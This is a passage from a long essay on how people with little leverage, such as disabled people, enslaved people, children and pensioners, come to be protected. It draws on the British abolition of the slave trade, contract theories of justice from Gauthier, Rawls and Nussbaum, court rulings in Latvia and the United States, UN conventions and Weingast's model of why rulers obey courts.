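Britain shows how much could depend on who opposed sterilisation. The British scientist Francis Galton had coined the word "eugenics", and eugenicists campaigned there for decades, yet Parliament rejected a bill for voluntary sterilisation in 1931 and never passed one. Catholics and much of the labour movement opposed it, and both had votes. People in British institutions were about as powerless as those in Virginia, but more of the people with power objected to sterilising them. British law still allowed officials to lock many of them away for life.

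American sterilisation laws also outlived the science behind them. Geneticists had discredited much of it by the 1940s, but some states kept sterilising people into the 1970s, and Virginia did not repeal its law until 1974. Once officials have built their routines around a norm, it can keep harming people long after most experts have abandoned it.

### Britain and the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is one of the best examples of powerful people accepting losses to free others. In 1805, British ships carried more than half of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to make other countries stop.

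Kaufmann and Pape estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost the country about 1.8 percent of its national income each year from 1808 to 1867 and led to roughly 5,000 British deaths.

| Cost to Britain | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal work | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
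| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Total, as Kaufmann and Pape give it | 1.78% |

The rows actually add up to 1.95 percent. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so that row may overlap with another.

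The historian Alan Lester criticises people who quote the total as if it were the cost of the navy's patrols. The patrols and diplomacy cost only 0.05 percent. Nearly all the rest is income that Britain would have earned by continuing to trade in people and the goods they produced. Giving up income from wrongdoing may not be a sacrifice, but it is still evidence of what norms can achieve, because people with power gave up profits that the enslaved could not have forced them to give up. Forgoing this income was probably easier than paying the same sum in taxes, since nobody received a bill for it.

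When Parliament abolished slavery in the colonies in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million, a sign of their leverage, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the payment at about 5 percent of a year's GDP and defends it as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. The formerly enslaved had to keep working as "apprentices" for the same masters until another wave of petitions led to their freedom in 1838. Enslaved people also had some power, because they could rebel. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people and burned chapels, which disgusted many voters in Britain.

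Most Britons thought slavery wrong by the mid-eighteenth century, according to Kaufmann and Pape, but for decades hardly anyone acted. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains the timing of the abolition movement partly by the American Revolution and its aftermath, when a small group committed itself to ending the slave trade. By 1792 abolitionists had collected about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of all adult men.

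Only about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to abolition on religious grounds, but they could still win because other politicians stood to gain from supporting them. Conservatives hoped to look responsive to the public without giving more people the vote, and their Whig rivals saw abolition as the most reform they could get. Kaufmann and Pape call this arrangement a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade votes on one another's favourite bills. The "saints" agreed on little except slavery, so they had no other votes to trade, and their allies had to settle for a better public image.

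The abolitionist movement became much stronger after the electoral reform of 1832. Many abolitionists were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. Dissenters now made up about 21 percent of the electorate, while the gap between the main parties was between 4 and 16 percent of the vote at the elections from 1835 to 1857. Many were also willing to change their vote over slavery. Wesleyan Methodists, for example, usually leaned conservative but voted mainly on this issue in the early 1830s. Like retirees who vote on their pensions, these Dissenters had influence because they were a large group willing to vote on a single issue, but they used it to help enslaved people rather than themselves.

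Even the British antislavery movement lost when a large part of the public mobilised against it. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to stop favouring sugar from Britain's own colonies, which would have let in cheaper sugar grown by slaves. Thirty-three Whig members deserted the government, and it fell. Five years later, under pressure from consumers and free traders, Parliament ended the preference, and demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil rose.

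Kaufmann and Pape also find that many abolitionists cared less about strangers than one might expect. These abolitionists feared that God would punish England for its sins, and they saw slavery as part of the same corruption that let the Church of England harass their own chapels. The people on the slave ships benefited because some English voters thought freeing them served England's own needs.

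Historians disagree about how much the campaign achieved. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts, including a short undeclared war on Brazil in 1850, with ending about 80 percent of the trade. Marginal Revolution summarises newer work by economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who find that the patrols themselves were at best modestly effective. The navy caught around 1,600 ships and took about 150,000 people off them, although Lester disputes that it simply set them free. The largest fall came when Brazil passed its own law in 1850, partly under British pressure. Gwee and Tan also found that ideology explained how members of Parliament voted on ending the patrols better than anything else did.

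Lester thinks Kaufmann and Pape in effect describe humanitarianism out of self-interest. That fairly describes the politicians who gave in to save their seats, but it doesn't explain why Dissenters threatened to vote them out. Dissenters paid more for sugar like everyone else, and Kaufmann and Pape found no material gain that made up for it.

The outcome depended on norms as well as leverage. The Dissenters would have had their votes in 1835 whatever they thought about slavery, and could have used them only to seek lower taxes or better treatment for their chapels. Their beliefs led them to use much of that power to help people who could give them nothing in return. But, as at Elm House, the norm would have achieved far less if the people who held it had nothing to withhold.

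### Did these norms begin as exchange?

Petersen, Sznycer and colleagues (2012) argue in *Who Deserves Help?* that our foraging ancestors survived partly through a small-scale version of social insurance. A hunter with a broken leg ate other people's meat and shared his own once he could hunt again. To manage such arrangements, in their view, people evolved compassion for those who had bad luck and anger at those who took without giving. A sceptic might say that all this morality is therefore really an old form of trade, and that if compassion evolved because it benefited the people who felt it, perhaps it will stop when it no longer benefits them.

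People can have a feeling today in situations unlike those that caused it to evolve. They probably like sweet food because sweetness used to be a good sign of energy, yet they also enjoy artificially sweetened drinks, which contain almost none. In the same way, people can feel the compassion that once led them to help injured hunters for a woman with a profound disability who will never repay anyone. A nurse who cares for her isn't secretly expecting something in return.

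In the Norwegian and British surveys, people cared rather little about whether a disabled claimant had worked or could work in future, and much more about blame. If exchange still sustained the norm, work should matter a great deal. Repayment also makes less sense when millions of strangers pay for each other's care. Nautilus' *How We Decide Who Deserves Our Help* (2026) notes that evolution can explain favours between two people fairly easily, but that the explanation is less clear in larger groups.

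Evolution is also too slow to explain the changes in how disabled people were treated over the last 150 years. The Virginians who sterilised Carrie Buck had much the same inherited feelings as the Pennsylvanian parents who got their disabled children into school in 1971. Conde-Valverde and colleagues note that people with Down syndrome lived nine years on average in 1929 and now live more than 60 in rich countries. They credit much of this increase to medicine, but also some to greater social protection.

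Help for people who cannot repay it may still depend indirectly on exchange. A man who abandons his disabled brother may lose his friends' respect, and perhaps their help. The brother has no leverage over him, but the friends do, and they use it because they share the norm against abandoning him. People can enforce the norm this way for a very long time without expecting the brother to repay them. This works only while the people who might neglect him still need the good opinion of people who would object.

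The old concern with fair exchange also affects whom the norm covers. People don't suspect a woman with a profound disability of laziness, because nobody thinks she could try harder. A healthy man who lives on other people's work needs food and a home as much as she does, but people who willingly pay for her care may resent supporting him.

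## Whether a bargain among contributors can justify protecting non-contributors

Taxpayers may willingly pay for the care of a woman with a profound disability because they feel they ought to. That feeling is a *cause* of her protection, meaning something that leads people to protect her, but it doesn't establish that they ought to. That requires a *justification*, which is a good reason to protect her.

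Bismarck's motive for introducing pensions did not justify them. In 1889 he told the German parliament that it would be a great advantage to have 700,000 small pensioners drawing money from the state, especially people who otherwise had little to lose in an upheaval. Sá Valente, in *Ageing as Equals*, describes this as a strategy to reduce the risk of revolution, but defends pensions because they share out free time more fairly. Bismarck's motive doesn't weaken that defence, even though the defence doesn't explain why Germany got its pensions. A justification can also exist for years without any effect, as it did for Pennsylvania's disabled children, who had as good a claim to a school place before the 1971 settlement as after it.

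*Mutual-advantage theory* is the view that duties of justice arise from terms that benefit everyone who contributes to cooperation. Its great attraction is that even selfish people can see why they should accept such terms. But it seems to lead to a harsh conclusion:

1. Justice consists of the terms on which people cooperate for mutual benefit, so it covers only those who can benefit the others.
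2. Some people can offer the others no benefit.
3. Therefore justice does not cover them.

### How a bargain leaves people out

Suppose that Maria and Tom can each catch 4 fish a day alone, or 12 between them if they work together. Ruth can't fish and needs 2 a day to live. Any fish for Ruth would have to come out of the 12 that Maria and Tom can catch without her, so a purely selfish bargain gives her nothing. Tom may still feed her out of kindness, but if justice requires only what such a bargain would, he does her no injustice if he stops.

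Ruth's problem is that she has nothing to offer, not that she can't negotiate or sign anything. A brilliant negotiator with nothing to offer would do no better. Eggers points out in *Applied ethics* that modern supporters of the theory have a purely hypothetical agreement in mind, so nobody has to consent to it in person.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume reached a similar conclusion in 1751, in a passage that Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls controversial. Hume imagined rational creatures living among us but too weak ever to "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. *Hume on Resentment* notes that such creatures could obey orders, give up their possessions and resent their position, but the conventions that create rights would not benefit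 them.

Gentle treatment gives people little protection if the strong can withdraw it at will. Hume himself added that Europeans felt so superior to the people he called Indians that they abandoned all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them.

The philosopher David Gauthier developed the most rigorous modern version of the theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). *Beyond the Social Contract* (Nussbaum 2003) quotes his remark that the main problem is not care for the aged, who have earned it through their earlier work, but care for "the handicapped", where "the services required exceed any possible products". Gauthier accepted that people born with such disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. That description doesn't fit the many disabled people whose work is worth far more than the support they need. Selfish workers can be relied on to repay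 even the aged only under a threat like the one in Hammond's Pension Game.

John Rawls did not draw Gauthier's conclusion, but he postponed the question. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose from behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides their own class, talents and beliefs from them. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor has a reason to look after the poor. But Rawls assumed that everyone would be a "fully cooperating" member of society throughout adult life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013), he took this to exclude people with severe and permanent disabilities and left their treatment to later legislation. The people behind the veil know they won't turn out to be Ruth, so they have a selfish reason not to support her.

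Rawls later conceded that his theory might fail here. He wrote that either political justice doesn't cover everything or his theory was wrong about this case, and that nobody could tell how serious a fault that was without examining the case.

### Who counts as a contributor

Some philosophers reply that the argument greatly overestimates how many people have nothing to offer. Sean Aas counts compliance with society's basic institutions as a contribution, one that many seriously disabled people can make. In *Disability and the Social Contract*, Silvers and Stein (2007) cite Lawrence Becker's view that a fitting return need not match the original benefit in kind or quantity. A man who can't work might offer his neighbours good company in return for their help. But selfish bargainers won't give much in exchange for good company, and a woman in late dementia may be unable to offer even that.

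Becker also argues that selfish, hard-bargaining people, whom he calls the "tough crowd", would provide for disabled people because they and those they love are vulnerable too. In the fishing example, if Ruth is Tom's sister, he can refuse to work with Maria unless Ruth gets 2 fish. That leaves 5 each for Tom and Maria, which is still more than the 4 Maria would catch alone. But Ruth then eats because Tom can withhold his cooperation, and this proxy leverage would not help her if nobody loved her.

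Allen Buchanan has argued that a person's ability to contribute depends partly on how other people choose to cooperate. Suppose Maria and Tom catch 12 fish with spears, which Ruth can't use. If they switched to nets, which Ruth can mend, the three of them would catch 13. But Ruth would get 2 of those, leaving Maria and Tom with 11. They therefore do better to keep using spears and describe Ruth as someone who can't contribute.

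Under mutual-advantage theory, Ruth has no grounds to complain about this choice, because she has nothing to offer until the others make it. Disabled people who look for work and can't find it may be in much the same position. But Buchanan's point doesn't help people who could not contribute under any arrangement, and the argument matters most for them.

### Claims that nobody has to earn

A more direct reply rejects the idea that justice exists only for mutual benefit. In *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), Buchanan contrasted theories that base a person's claims on her usefulness to others with *subject-centred* theories, which base them on features of the person herself, such as her needs. On a subject-centred theory, Ruth has a claim to food because she is hungry and can suffer, whether or not she does anything for Maria and Tom.

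Supporters of this view have to say which features matter. If they choose the ability to reason, the theory may still leave out some people with profound intellectual disabilities. A criterion based on the ability to suffer includes them, but it also includes animals, which only some supporters welcome. Being human covers exactly the people most of us want to cover, but supporters then have to explain why species membership matters morally.

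Reciprocity may still have a smaller role. *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* argues that people's duty to give each other fair shares depends on a reasonable assurance that those who are able to do their part will do it, and is not repayment for benefits already received. On this view, a woman who can't work keeps her full claim, but a healthy neighbour who could help but refuses may weaken his. In surveys, the public draws a similar distinction, though that doesn't prove it is right.

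The philosopher Martha Nussbaum also denies that mutual advantage is the purpose of society. She starts from the idea that people are social animals whose dignity doesn't depend on being especially rational. In her view, a just society must bring every citizen up to a minimum level of certain *capabilities*, which are real opportunities to, for example, stay healthy, form attachments, play and take part in politics.

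Nussbaum describes two young people. Jamie Bérubé, who has Down syndrome, was three when his father wrote about him. One therapist was strengthening his tongue muscles, another was teaching him sign language, and he went to an ordinary preschool. He will probably hold a job one day. Sesha Kittay was in her late twenties when Nussbaum wrote about her. She loves music and hugs her parents, but she will never walk, talk or read. An investor might pay for Jamie's therapy in the hope of a return, but would see no point in paying for Sesha's care. Nussbaum thinks society should support both for the same reason.

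Sesha is also the hardest case for the theory, because no amount of money will bring her up to every threshold. Nussbaum later suggested that a surrogate could exercise political rights, such as voting, on behalf of someone like Sesha. David Wasserman and Jeff McMahan doubt that those rights would mean much to a person with the most severe intellectual disabilities if someone else had to exercise them. Nussbaum could lower the threshold for Sesha, but then it would no longer be the same for everyone. If Nussbaum keeps the threshold where it is, she needs another rule for when society has done enough.

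### Dependency and trust

In *Love's Labor* (1999), Sesha's mother, the philosopher Eva Kittay, criticises the assumption that society consists of independent adults who come together to make a deal. Everybody begins life as a baby, and many people need a lot of help at the end of it. The people who provide that care can't easily hold down a job or bargain for good terms while they are doing it. Nussbaum cites an American government estimate from 1998 that nearly one household in four was caring at home for a relative or friend over fifty.

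Kittay's point undermines the division between contributors and everyone else, since every contributor depended on someone to feed and wash her before she could contribute. It also gives carers their own claim to support. The Kittays could look after Sesha for long hours partly because they had flexible jobs and could pay for help, mostly from women who did not earn much.

But the fact that everyone depends on others at some point doesn't mean a selfish adult should pay for Sesha's care, since he is past any risk of being born with cerebral palsy. To justify her care, Kittay also needs the moral premise that people who survived because others cared for them ought to see that others get care in turn. Many people will accept this, but a selfish bargainer has no reason to.

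In *Justice through Trust*, Silvers and Francis (2005) propose a social contract based on trust instead of bargaining. They complain that theories of care and capability tend to treat disabled people as passive recipients. People who can't bargain can still trust others and earn their trust. When a woman with an intellectual disability trusts a new carer to bathe her, and the carer proves trustworthy, they help create a society in which people can rely on each other. She needn't repay the carer directly, because everyone benefits from the climate of trust.

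Silvers and Francis point out that agreements haven't always required an exchange. American law came to insist that each side receive something only in the nineteenth century. They also dispute Nussbaum's claim that society simply excluded disabled people when the early contract theorists were writing. The writer Samuel Johnson was blind in one eye, deaf in one ear and sometimes too depressed to get out of bed, and his contemporaries saw him as a brilliant man with some oddities. (He also wrote a famous dictionary, so he is poor evidence about people with nothing to offer.)

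Their account has trouble with people whose trust makes no difference to anyone else. Suppose staff on a closed ward neglect a man in late dementia, and nobody outside ever hears of it. General trust may be as strong as before. If his claim to protection depended on what he contributed to that trust, he would have lost that claim, although he is exactly the sort of person who needs one. If he still has a claim, it must have some other basis.

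### Putting disability behind the veil

An obvious repair to Rawls's theory is to hide disability behind the veil of ignorance, along with wealth and talent. Henry Richardson argues that Rawls's method works without assuming that nobody has a severe and permanent disability. Someone who might turn out to be Sesha would want Sesha to have good care. Nussbaum agrees that this largely solves the problem of exclusion, but replies that the change departs from Rawls more than Richardson admits. She thinks the theory stops being a contract theory once the parties need not be roughly equal or have anything to exchange.

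It is hard to say how much people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would agree to spend on people with severe disabilities. Rawls measured how well off people were by their income and wealth, but suppose we also count disability and follow him in giving priority to the worst off. If another £10,000 always improves the worst-off person's life very slightly, people behind the veil would have to keep paying until everyone else was nearly as badly off. If they aimed instead for the highest average welfare, they might give that person very little, because the same £10,000 could do more for somebody else.

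Cynthia Stark offers a compromise. She keeps Rawls's assumption that everyone can contribute while people choose the basic principles of justice, and drops it when they draw up a constitution. *An Incomplete Inclusion of Non-Cooperators into a Rawlsian Theory of Justice* argues that her proposal doesn't fully include people who can't contribute. One worry is that people would settle the principles for sharing income before considering anyone who couldn't earn any.

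The veil also can't determine who belongs behind it. Somebody has to decide that the parties might turn out to be Sesha, and anyone who decides this already believes that her interests count. The veil may then be a good way to work out what other people owe her, but her claim comes from that earlier moral judgement, not from the imaginary agreement.

### Whether a baby can have rights

People who agree that adults must feed a baby can still disagree about whether the baby has a *right* to food. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart defended the *will theory*, on which having a right means having the power to enforce or waive another person's duty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Children's Rights*). For example, a woman who lends her brother £50 can insist on repayment or let him off. A baby can't enforce or waive a duty, so on this theory adults may have a duty to feed her, but she has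 no right to food. The same is true of people with the most severe intellectual disabilities.

In 1976, Neil MacCormick used children as a test case for the will theory of rights. He argued that children obviously have rights, so the theory must be false (Giesinger 2019). He favoured the *interest theory*, which *What Is the Will Theory of Rights?* explains as the view that rights protect people's interests by placing duties on other people. For example, a baby has an interest in food whether or not she can demand it.

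A defender of the will theory can reply that parents exercise the baby's rights for her. But a mother can't waive her baby's claim to be fed the way a lender can forgive a loan, and the baby most needs protection when her parents neglect her. The theory also fits the law of compensation rather badly. If a carer wrongfully injures a child, Western legal systems require compensation for the child, even though she had no control over anyone's duty.

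The interest theory has the opposite problem, because it implies too many rights. If the woman plans to spend her £50 on a birthday present for her son, the boy has an interest in her brother repaying it, but hardly anyone would say he has a right to the repayment. Supporters of the theory therefore need a test for which interests give rise to rights, and they disagree about what it should be.

Even if MacCormick's definition is correct, a baby still depends on other people for food. An essay by Carl Wellman, reprinted in *Rights* (Nino, 1992), lists the people who uphold a right to personal security. Potential attackers have to refrain, bystanders have to help or call the police, and officers, prosecutors and judges have to do their jobs. The victim can also resist, and when the victim is a baby, only that resistance is missing. Wellman adds that in 1870 the American constitution barred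 states from denying citizens the vote because of race, yet legislators, officials and white neighbours kept many Black citizens from voting for generations.

### Whom a justification moves

Mutual-advantage theory can explain why people would follow moral rules more easily than its rivals can. Moore notes in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality* that self-interest is an unproblematic motive, so it is easy to explain why we would follow rules that further our interests. The arguments that cover Sesha appeal to people who already care about something besides themselves, such as fairness, dignity or need. Someone who cares about none of these could find no mistake in Nussbaum's reasoning and still refuse to pay for Sesha's support, even though refusing may be wrong.

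Arguments about what is right can still change what happens. Nino recalls the military regime that ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983 and caused at least 9,000 deaths. Lawyers appealed to rights that even the regime's own laws recognised, and they persuaded some judges, who had enough authority to get some unjustly detained people released. The lawyers did not persuade the officers who ran the killings. The protection that a good justification gives people depends on how much power its supporters have.

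A selfish agent who rejects all of this could still keep a bargain with Maria, because he gains from it. But if Tom is such an agent and finds a way to catch 12 fish without her, she will be in Ruth's position.

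## Laws, courts and guardians

Ruth, who can't fish, would be safer if Maria and Tom lived under a law that gave her 2 fish a day. They may already believe that they ought to feed her, but the law would set the amount before a bad week, when they might decide that 1 fish is enough. If Tom stopped, Ruth could complain to a magistrate who is stronger than Tom and could enforce the law without liking her. Tom also couldn't count on shrinking her share a little each month unnoticed, because the neighbours could compare it with the written figure. He would have to break the law openly or argue for its repeal.

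All of this depends on the magistrate. If he lives on fish that Tom catches, he may decide that Ruth's case can wait.

### Two pensions in court

In June 2009 Latvia's economy was collapsing. Output that quarter was 19.6 percent lower than a year earlier, and the government relied on foreign loans. Parliament cut old-age pensions by 10 percent until the end of 2012, and by 70 percent for pensioners who also had a job. Pensioners sent the Constitutional Court more than 9,000 complaints before it asked them to stop (Magone, 2009, *Constitutional Court overrules government on pensions*).

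In its *Judgment* of 21 December 2009, the Constitutional Court of Latvia struck down both cuts. The judges accepted that a state may reduce pensions in an emergency, but they objected that parliament had not seriously studied any alternative and had taken the same 10 percent from the poorest pensioners as from the richest. They also objected that working pensioners had about two weeks to react, when those who wanted to quit and keep their pensions had to give their employers a month's notice. The judges held that a temporary cut would have been lawful only if parliament had treated some groups more gently and promised to repay the money.

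The government argued that its lenders had required the cuts, but the judges found no evidence that the lenders had asked for these specific cuts. Ministers had offered the cuts in a loan agreement that parliament never properly approved, and the judges ruled that ministers could not weaken a constitutional right through a promise to foreign lenders.

The written constitution also made the retreat hard to hide. An official note attached to the bill had warned that the cuts might be unconstitutional, and the judges quoted it. They also traced part of the pension fund's trouble to a new benefit for parents, which parliament had begun paying from the same fund in 2008 without raising contributions. Its planned cost over about thirteen months was as large as the cuts' planned savings for 2009.

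Latvia had to restore full pensions by March 2010 and repay the withheld money by July 2015. The judges allowed this delay because paying at once could have endangered the budget that funded everyone's pension. They still took a risk, because the ruling cast doubt on a €7.5 billion bailout, according to DW's *No pension cuts* (2009).

American pensioners have much weaker rights. Ephram Nestor moved to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and qualified for Social Security in 1955. The next year the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, and it stopped his pension under a 1954 law. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled against him five to four. The majority held that workers do not build up a property right in their future benefits, because the programme has to adapt to changing conditions and Congress had kept the power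 to alter or repeal any part of it.

The Constitution still protected Nestor from a completely arbitrary cut, but the majority easily found a reason for this one, since a pensioner abroad doesn't spend his pension in American shops. In the majority's view, it didn't matter whether Congress had actually had this reason in mind. The US Supreme Court later repeated that paying Social Security tax does not limit Congress's power over the benefits, and the Congressional Research Service (2014) still described the law this way.

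Latvian pensioners had much stronger legal protection than American ones, but they still lived on reduced pensions for months, while Congress has never cut every American retiree's monthly payment by a tenth. Older Americans' letters to Congress have probably done more for most of them than the Constitution has. Nestor could not rely on other retirees to defend him, because he had no vote, he lived in another country, and most Americans detested communists. He had no constitutional right to his pension, although such a right would have been worth more to him than to almost any other pensioner.

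The Latvian pensioners could vote, and an election was due in 2010, so their victory can't show what a court would do for people who can't vote. But their votes had not stopped parliament from passing the cuts. The court gave them a second chance, before judges who had to give reasons for their decision.

### Whom American courts treat as powerless

American judges have a theory about people like Nestor who cannot protect themselves through politics. In 1938 the Supreme Court upheld an ordinary law about milk in *United States v. Carolene Products*, but Justice Harlan Fiske Stone suggested in a footnote that judges might need to be stricter about laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities". He reasoned that voters can usually repeal a bad law, but prejudice may prevent this when the law harms a minority that no other group will ally with.

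Judges later turned this idea into levels of scrutiny. A law that classifies people by race must serve a compelling purpose and fit it closely, while one that classifies them by sex must serve an important purpose. Nearly all other laws need only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and courts generally defer to the legislature, as *Cleburne and the Pursuit of Equal Protection for Individuals With Mental Disorders* explains.

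The Supreme Court considered whether laws about people with intellectual disabilities need stricter scrutiny after a dispute over a house in Cleburne, Texas. A company wanted to open a home there for 13 adults with intellectual disabilities. The city classified it as a "hospital for the feeble-minded", which needed a special permit, and the council voted three to one to refuse the permit. The federal appeals court ruled for the company. It held that judges should examine laws about these people closely because they had suffered grotesque mistreatment and lacked political power.

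In *Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center, Inc.* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to review laws that single out people with intellectual disabilities more strictly than most other laws. The majority argued that disability is often a good reason to treat people differently, and that judges know less about it than legislators with expert advice. Stricter review, it said, might also discourage legislators from helping at all. And if judges gave this group special protection, they would find it hard to refuse it to the old, the mentally ill and the infirm.

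The majority also argued that people with intellectual disabilities were not politically powerless. Congress had banned discrimination in programmes it funded and had required schools to teach disabled children. Texas had passed a law giving people with intellectual disabilities the right to live in a group home. The majority reasoned that such laws could hardly have passed without public support, and that the group was evidently able to get legislators' attention.

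The majority inferred from the protection people had (*P*) that their power (*L*) must be high. But *P* also depends on *N*. Legislators may have acted because voters thought it right, or because parents campaigned, as they had in Pennsylvania. People who depend on others' goodwill most need a court when that goodwill fails, and by then the old laws show only that they once had it. Justice Thurgood Marshall added in a separate opinion that when the Court began to examine sex discrimination more closely in the 1970s, it had treated new laws against such discrimination as a reason for judges to do more, not less.

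The residents won even under the lenient test, because the justices found that the city had no rational ground for demanding a permit. The council had worried that pupils from the school across the street might bully the residents, but about 30 pupils with intellectual disabilities already went there. It had also pointed out that the house stood on a flood plain, but the city would have allowed a nursing home there without a special permit. The majority concluded that the city had required the permit out of prejudice.

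Nestor lost under the same test. In his case the Court supplied a reason for Congress, but in the disability case it rejected several reasons the city council had given. The difference may have a good legal explanation, since a city council is not Congress. The justices of 1985 probably also felt more sympathy for disabled people who wanted a home than the majority of 1960 had felt for a deported communist. If so, the norms of the time helped the residents by influencing the judges.

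### Conventions

The UN adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989, and every member state except the United States has ratified it. Under the convention, officials making decisions about a child must treat her best interests as a primary consideration, let her express a view, and give that view weight according to her age and maturity. The convention also covers health care, schooling and protection from violence, but states must provide the expensive parts only as far as their resources allow.

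The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities followed in 2006, and more than 190 parties have joined it. Disabled people's organisations helped to draft it. The text concentrates on living in the community, ordinary schooling and equality before the law, because these organisations did not want governments to treat disabled people as patients or objects of charity. In 2012 the US Senate voted 61 to 38 for the convention, five votes short of the two thirds it needed.

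Each convention has a committee of experts that reviews reports from governments. The committees can criticise a state and, under optional agreements, receive complaints from some individuals, but they have no police and cannot fine anyone.

Studies disagree about whether ratifying human rights treaties makes a difference. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) and found that countries that ratified these treaties often behaved no better than those that had not, and sometimes worse. She suggested that a government can gain respect by signing and then feel less pressure to improve. The political scientist Christopher Fariss later argued that part of this pattern comes from the measurements. Monitors have become stricter over the decades, so a country that behaves as it did in 1980 gets a worse score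 today. After he corrected for this, ratification was associated with better treatment.

The political scientist Beth Simmons found in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties matter most in countries that are neither stable democracies nor harsh dictatorships. People in a stable democracy can often get what they want without a treaty, and people in a harsh dictatorship can't safely demand it. In the countries in between, campaigners can quote a treaty and lawyers can sue under it. In her data, ratifying the children's convention was associated with less child labour and more immunisation. If her explanation is right, the convention helps children only by strengthening adults who are free to use it on their behalf, so it does little for a child who has no such adult.

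The effects of both conventions are hard to study. Most countries ratified the children's convention within a few years, so researchers have few countries that didn't ratify to compare them with. Governments that ratify early may also have already meant to improve.

Older people still have no such treaty, although they have more leverage than the other groups. Informal UN meetings on the subject began in 2011, according to The Straits Times' *Talks start on a UN treaty to protect older people*. In 2025 the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group to draft a treaty. GANHRI's *NHRIs contribute to first meeting of Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026) reports that delegations could not agree on a procedure at the group's first meeting in February 2026. The first week of real talks took place in Geneva in July, and the next session was set for 26 to 30 October (International Federation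 on Ageing, 2026).

Brazil's delegate described the proposed timetable at the *8th Meeting, 1st session of the Intergovernmental Working Group on Older Persons*. Brazil will take over the chair from Argentina in 2027, and facilitators will try to produce a complete first draft by October of that year, which states would discuss in November. The Czech Republic, Nigeria and Egypt asked whether that left enough time. Nigeria pointed out that some developing countries have only one or two officers in Geneva to cover every meeting.

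In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Canadian campaigner Margaret Gillis said she expected a fight over the treaty, because some governments fear new health costs and autocratic ones may try to weaken the text. Heidrun Mollenkopf, who is 85 and heads a European network of older people, hopes to live to see a treaty but fears she might not.

Groups did not get their own treaties in order of power, which would have put older people first and children last. Retirees who can defend their pensions by voting may have seen little need for a treaty. The abuses campaigners now describe happen mostly to older people who lack that power, such as nursing home residents with dementia whose carers drug them to keep them quiet.

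### Why anybody obeys a judge

The Latvian judges had no soldiers and could not collect taxes, yet the government had to find the money. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), by the political scientist Barry Weingast, offers an explanation for this kind of obedience. A ruler can mistreat some citizens as long as enough others tolerate it. He has to stop only if people who disagree about most things will resist together.

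Suppose a country has two groups, the Reds and the Blues, and the ruler tries to take 3 units from the Reds. Each group loses 1 unit if it resists, and resistance works only if both take part. The numbers are invented, but the structure is Weingast's.

| Who resists | What happens | Reds | Blues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | The ruler fails | −1 | −1 |
| Only the Reds | The ruler succeeds | −4 | 0 |
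| Only the Blues | The ruler succeeds | −3 | −1 |
| Nobody | The ruler succeeds | −3 | 0 |

If this happens only once, the Blues are better off staying at home whatever the Reds do. The Reds know this, so they stay at home too, and the ruler gets his 3. He can make sure the Blues stay at home by giving them a share.

The Blues have a reason to help if the ruler might attack them later. With the Reds' support, they would then lose 1 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the chance of such an attack is *p*, the Reds' future support is worth 2*p* to the Blues, so giving up 1 to help now is worthwhile when *p* is above one half. As in the Pension Game, this works only if nobody knows in advance which round will be the last.

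The groups also have to agree on what counts as an attack. The Reds may call a 10 percent cut in their pensions theft, while the Blues consider it a sensible saving in a bad year. Weingast argues that a constitution can draw a line that both groups recognise. His main example is the English settlement after the revolution of 1688, when the two main parties agreed on limits to the king's power and the king then had to respect them. A court helps by announcing to everyone at the same time that the government has crossed the line. On this account, judges are powerful because each opponent of the government learns from a ruling that the others now have the same reason to act.

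We can add another group, the Greys, who are too disabled to resist anyone. The Blues gain nothing by defending the Greys, who can never defend them in return. The Reds could force the Blues to defend the Greys by treating any attack on the Greys as an attack on the constitution, and by abandoning the Blues if they let it pass. Von Galen made a similar argument in 1941 when he warned his listeners that the state might kill them next. But the Reds and Blues could just as easily draw a clear line that excludes the Greys, and save themselves the trouble of defending them. Most white Southerners after 1870, for example, did not regard an attack on Black citizens' right to vote as an attack on themselves.

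Weingast's model can therefore explain why officials obey a law that protects the Greys once enough powerful people are willing to defend it, but not why those people would want the law to protect the Greys. They need a moral norm or relatives among the Greys to want that.

### Guardians and inspectors

A law is little use to someone who doesn't know that an official has broken it. The usual remedy is to give that person a representative who can understand on their behalf.

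In most countries a court can appoint a guardian for an adult who cannot make her own decisions. In the United States, the request usually comes from a relative, hospital or care home. A judge reads a medical report, may appoint a lawyer or visitor to speak to her, and holds a hearing. If he decides she can't manage, he gives the guardian power over her money, her personal life or both. A full order can take away her right to choose where she lives, sign a contract or marry, and in some states her right to vote. The guardian must act for her and report to the court, normally once a year.

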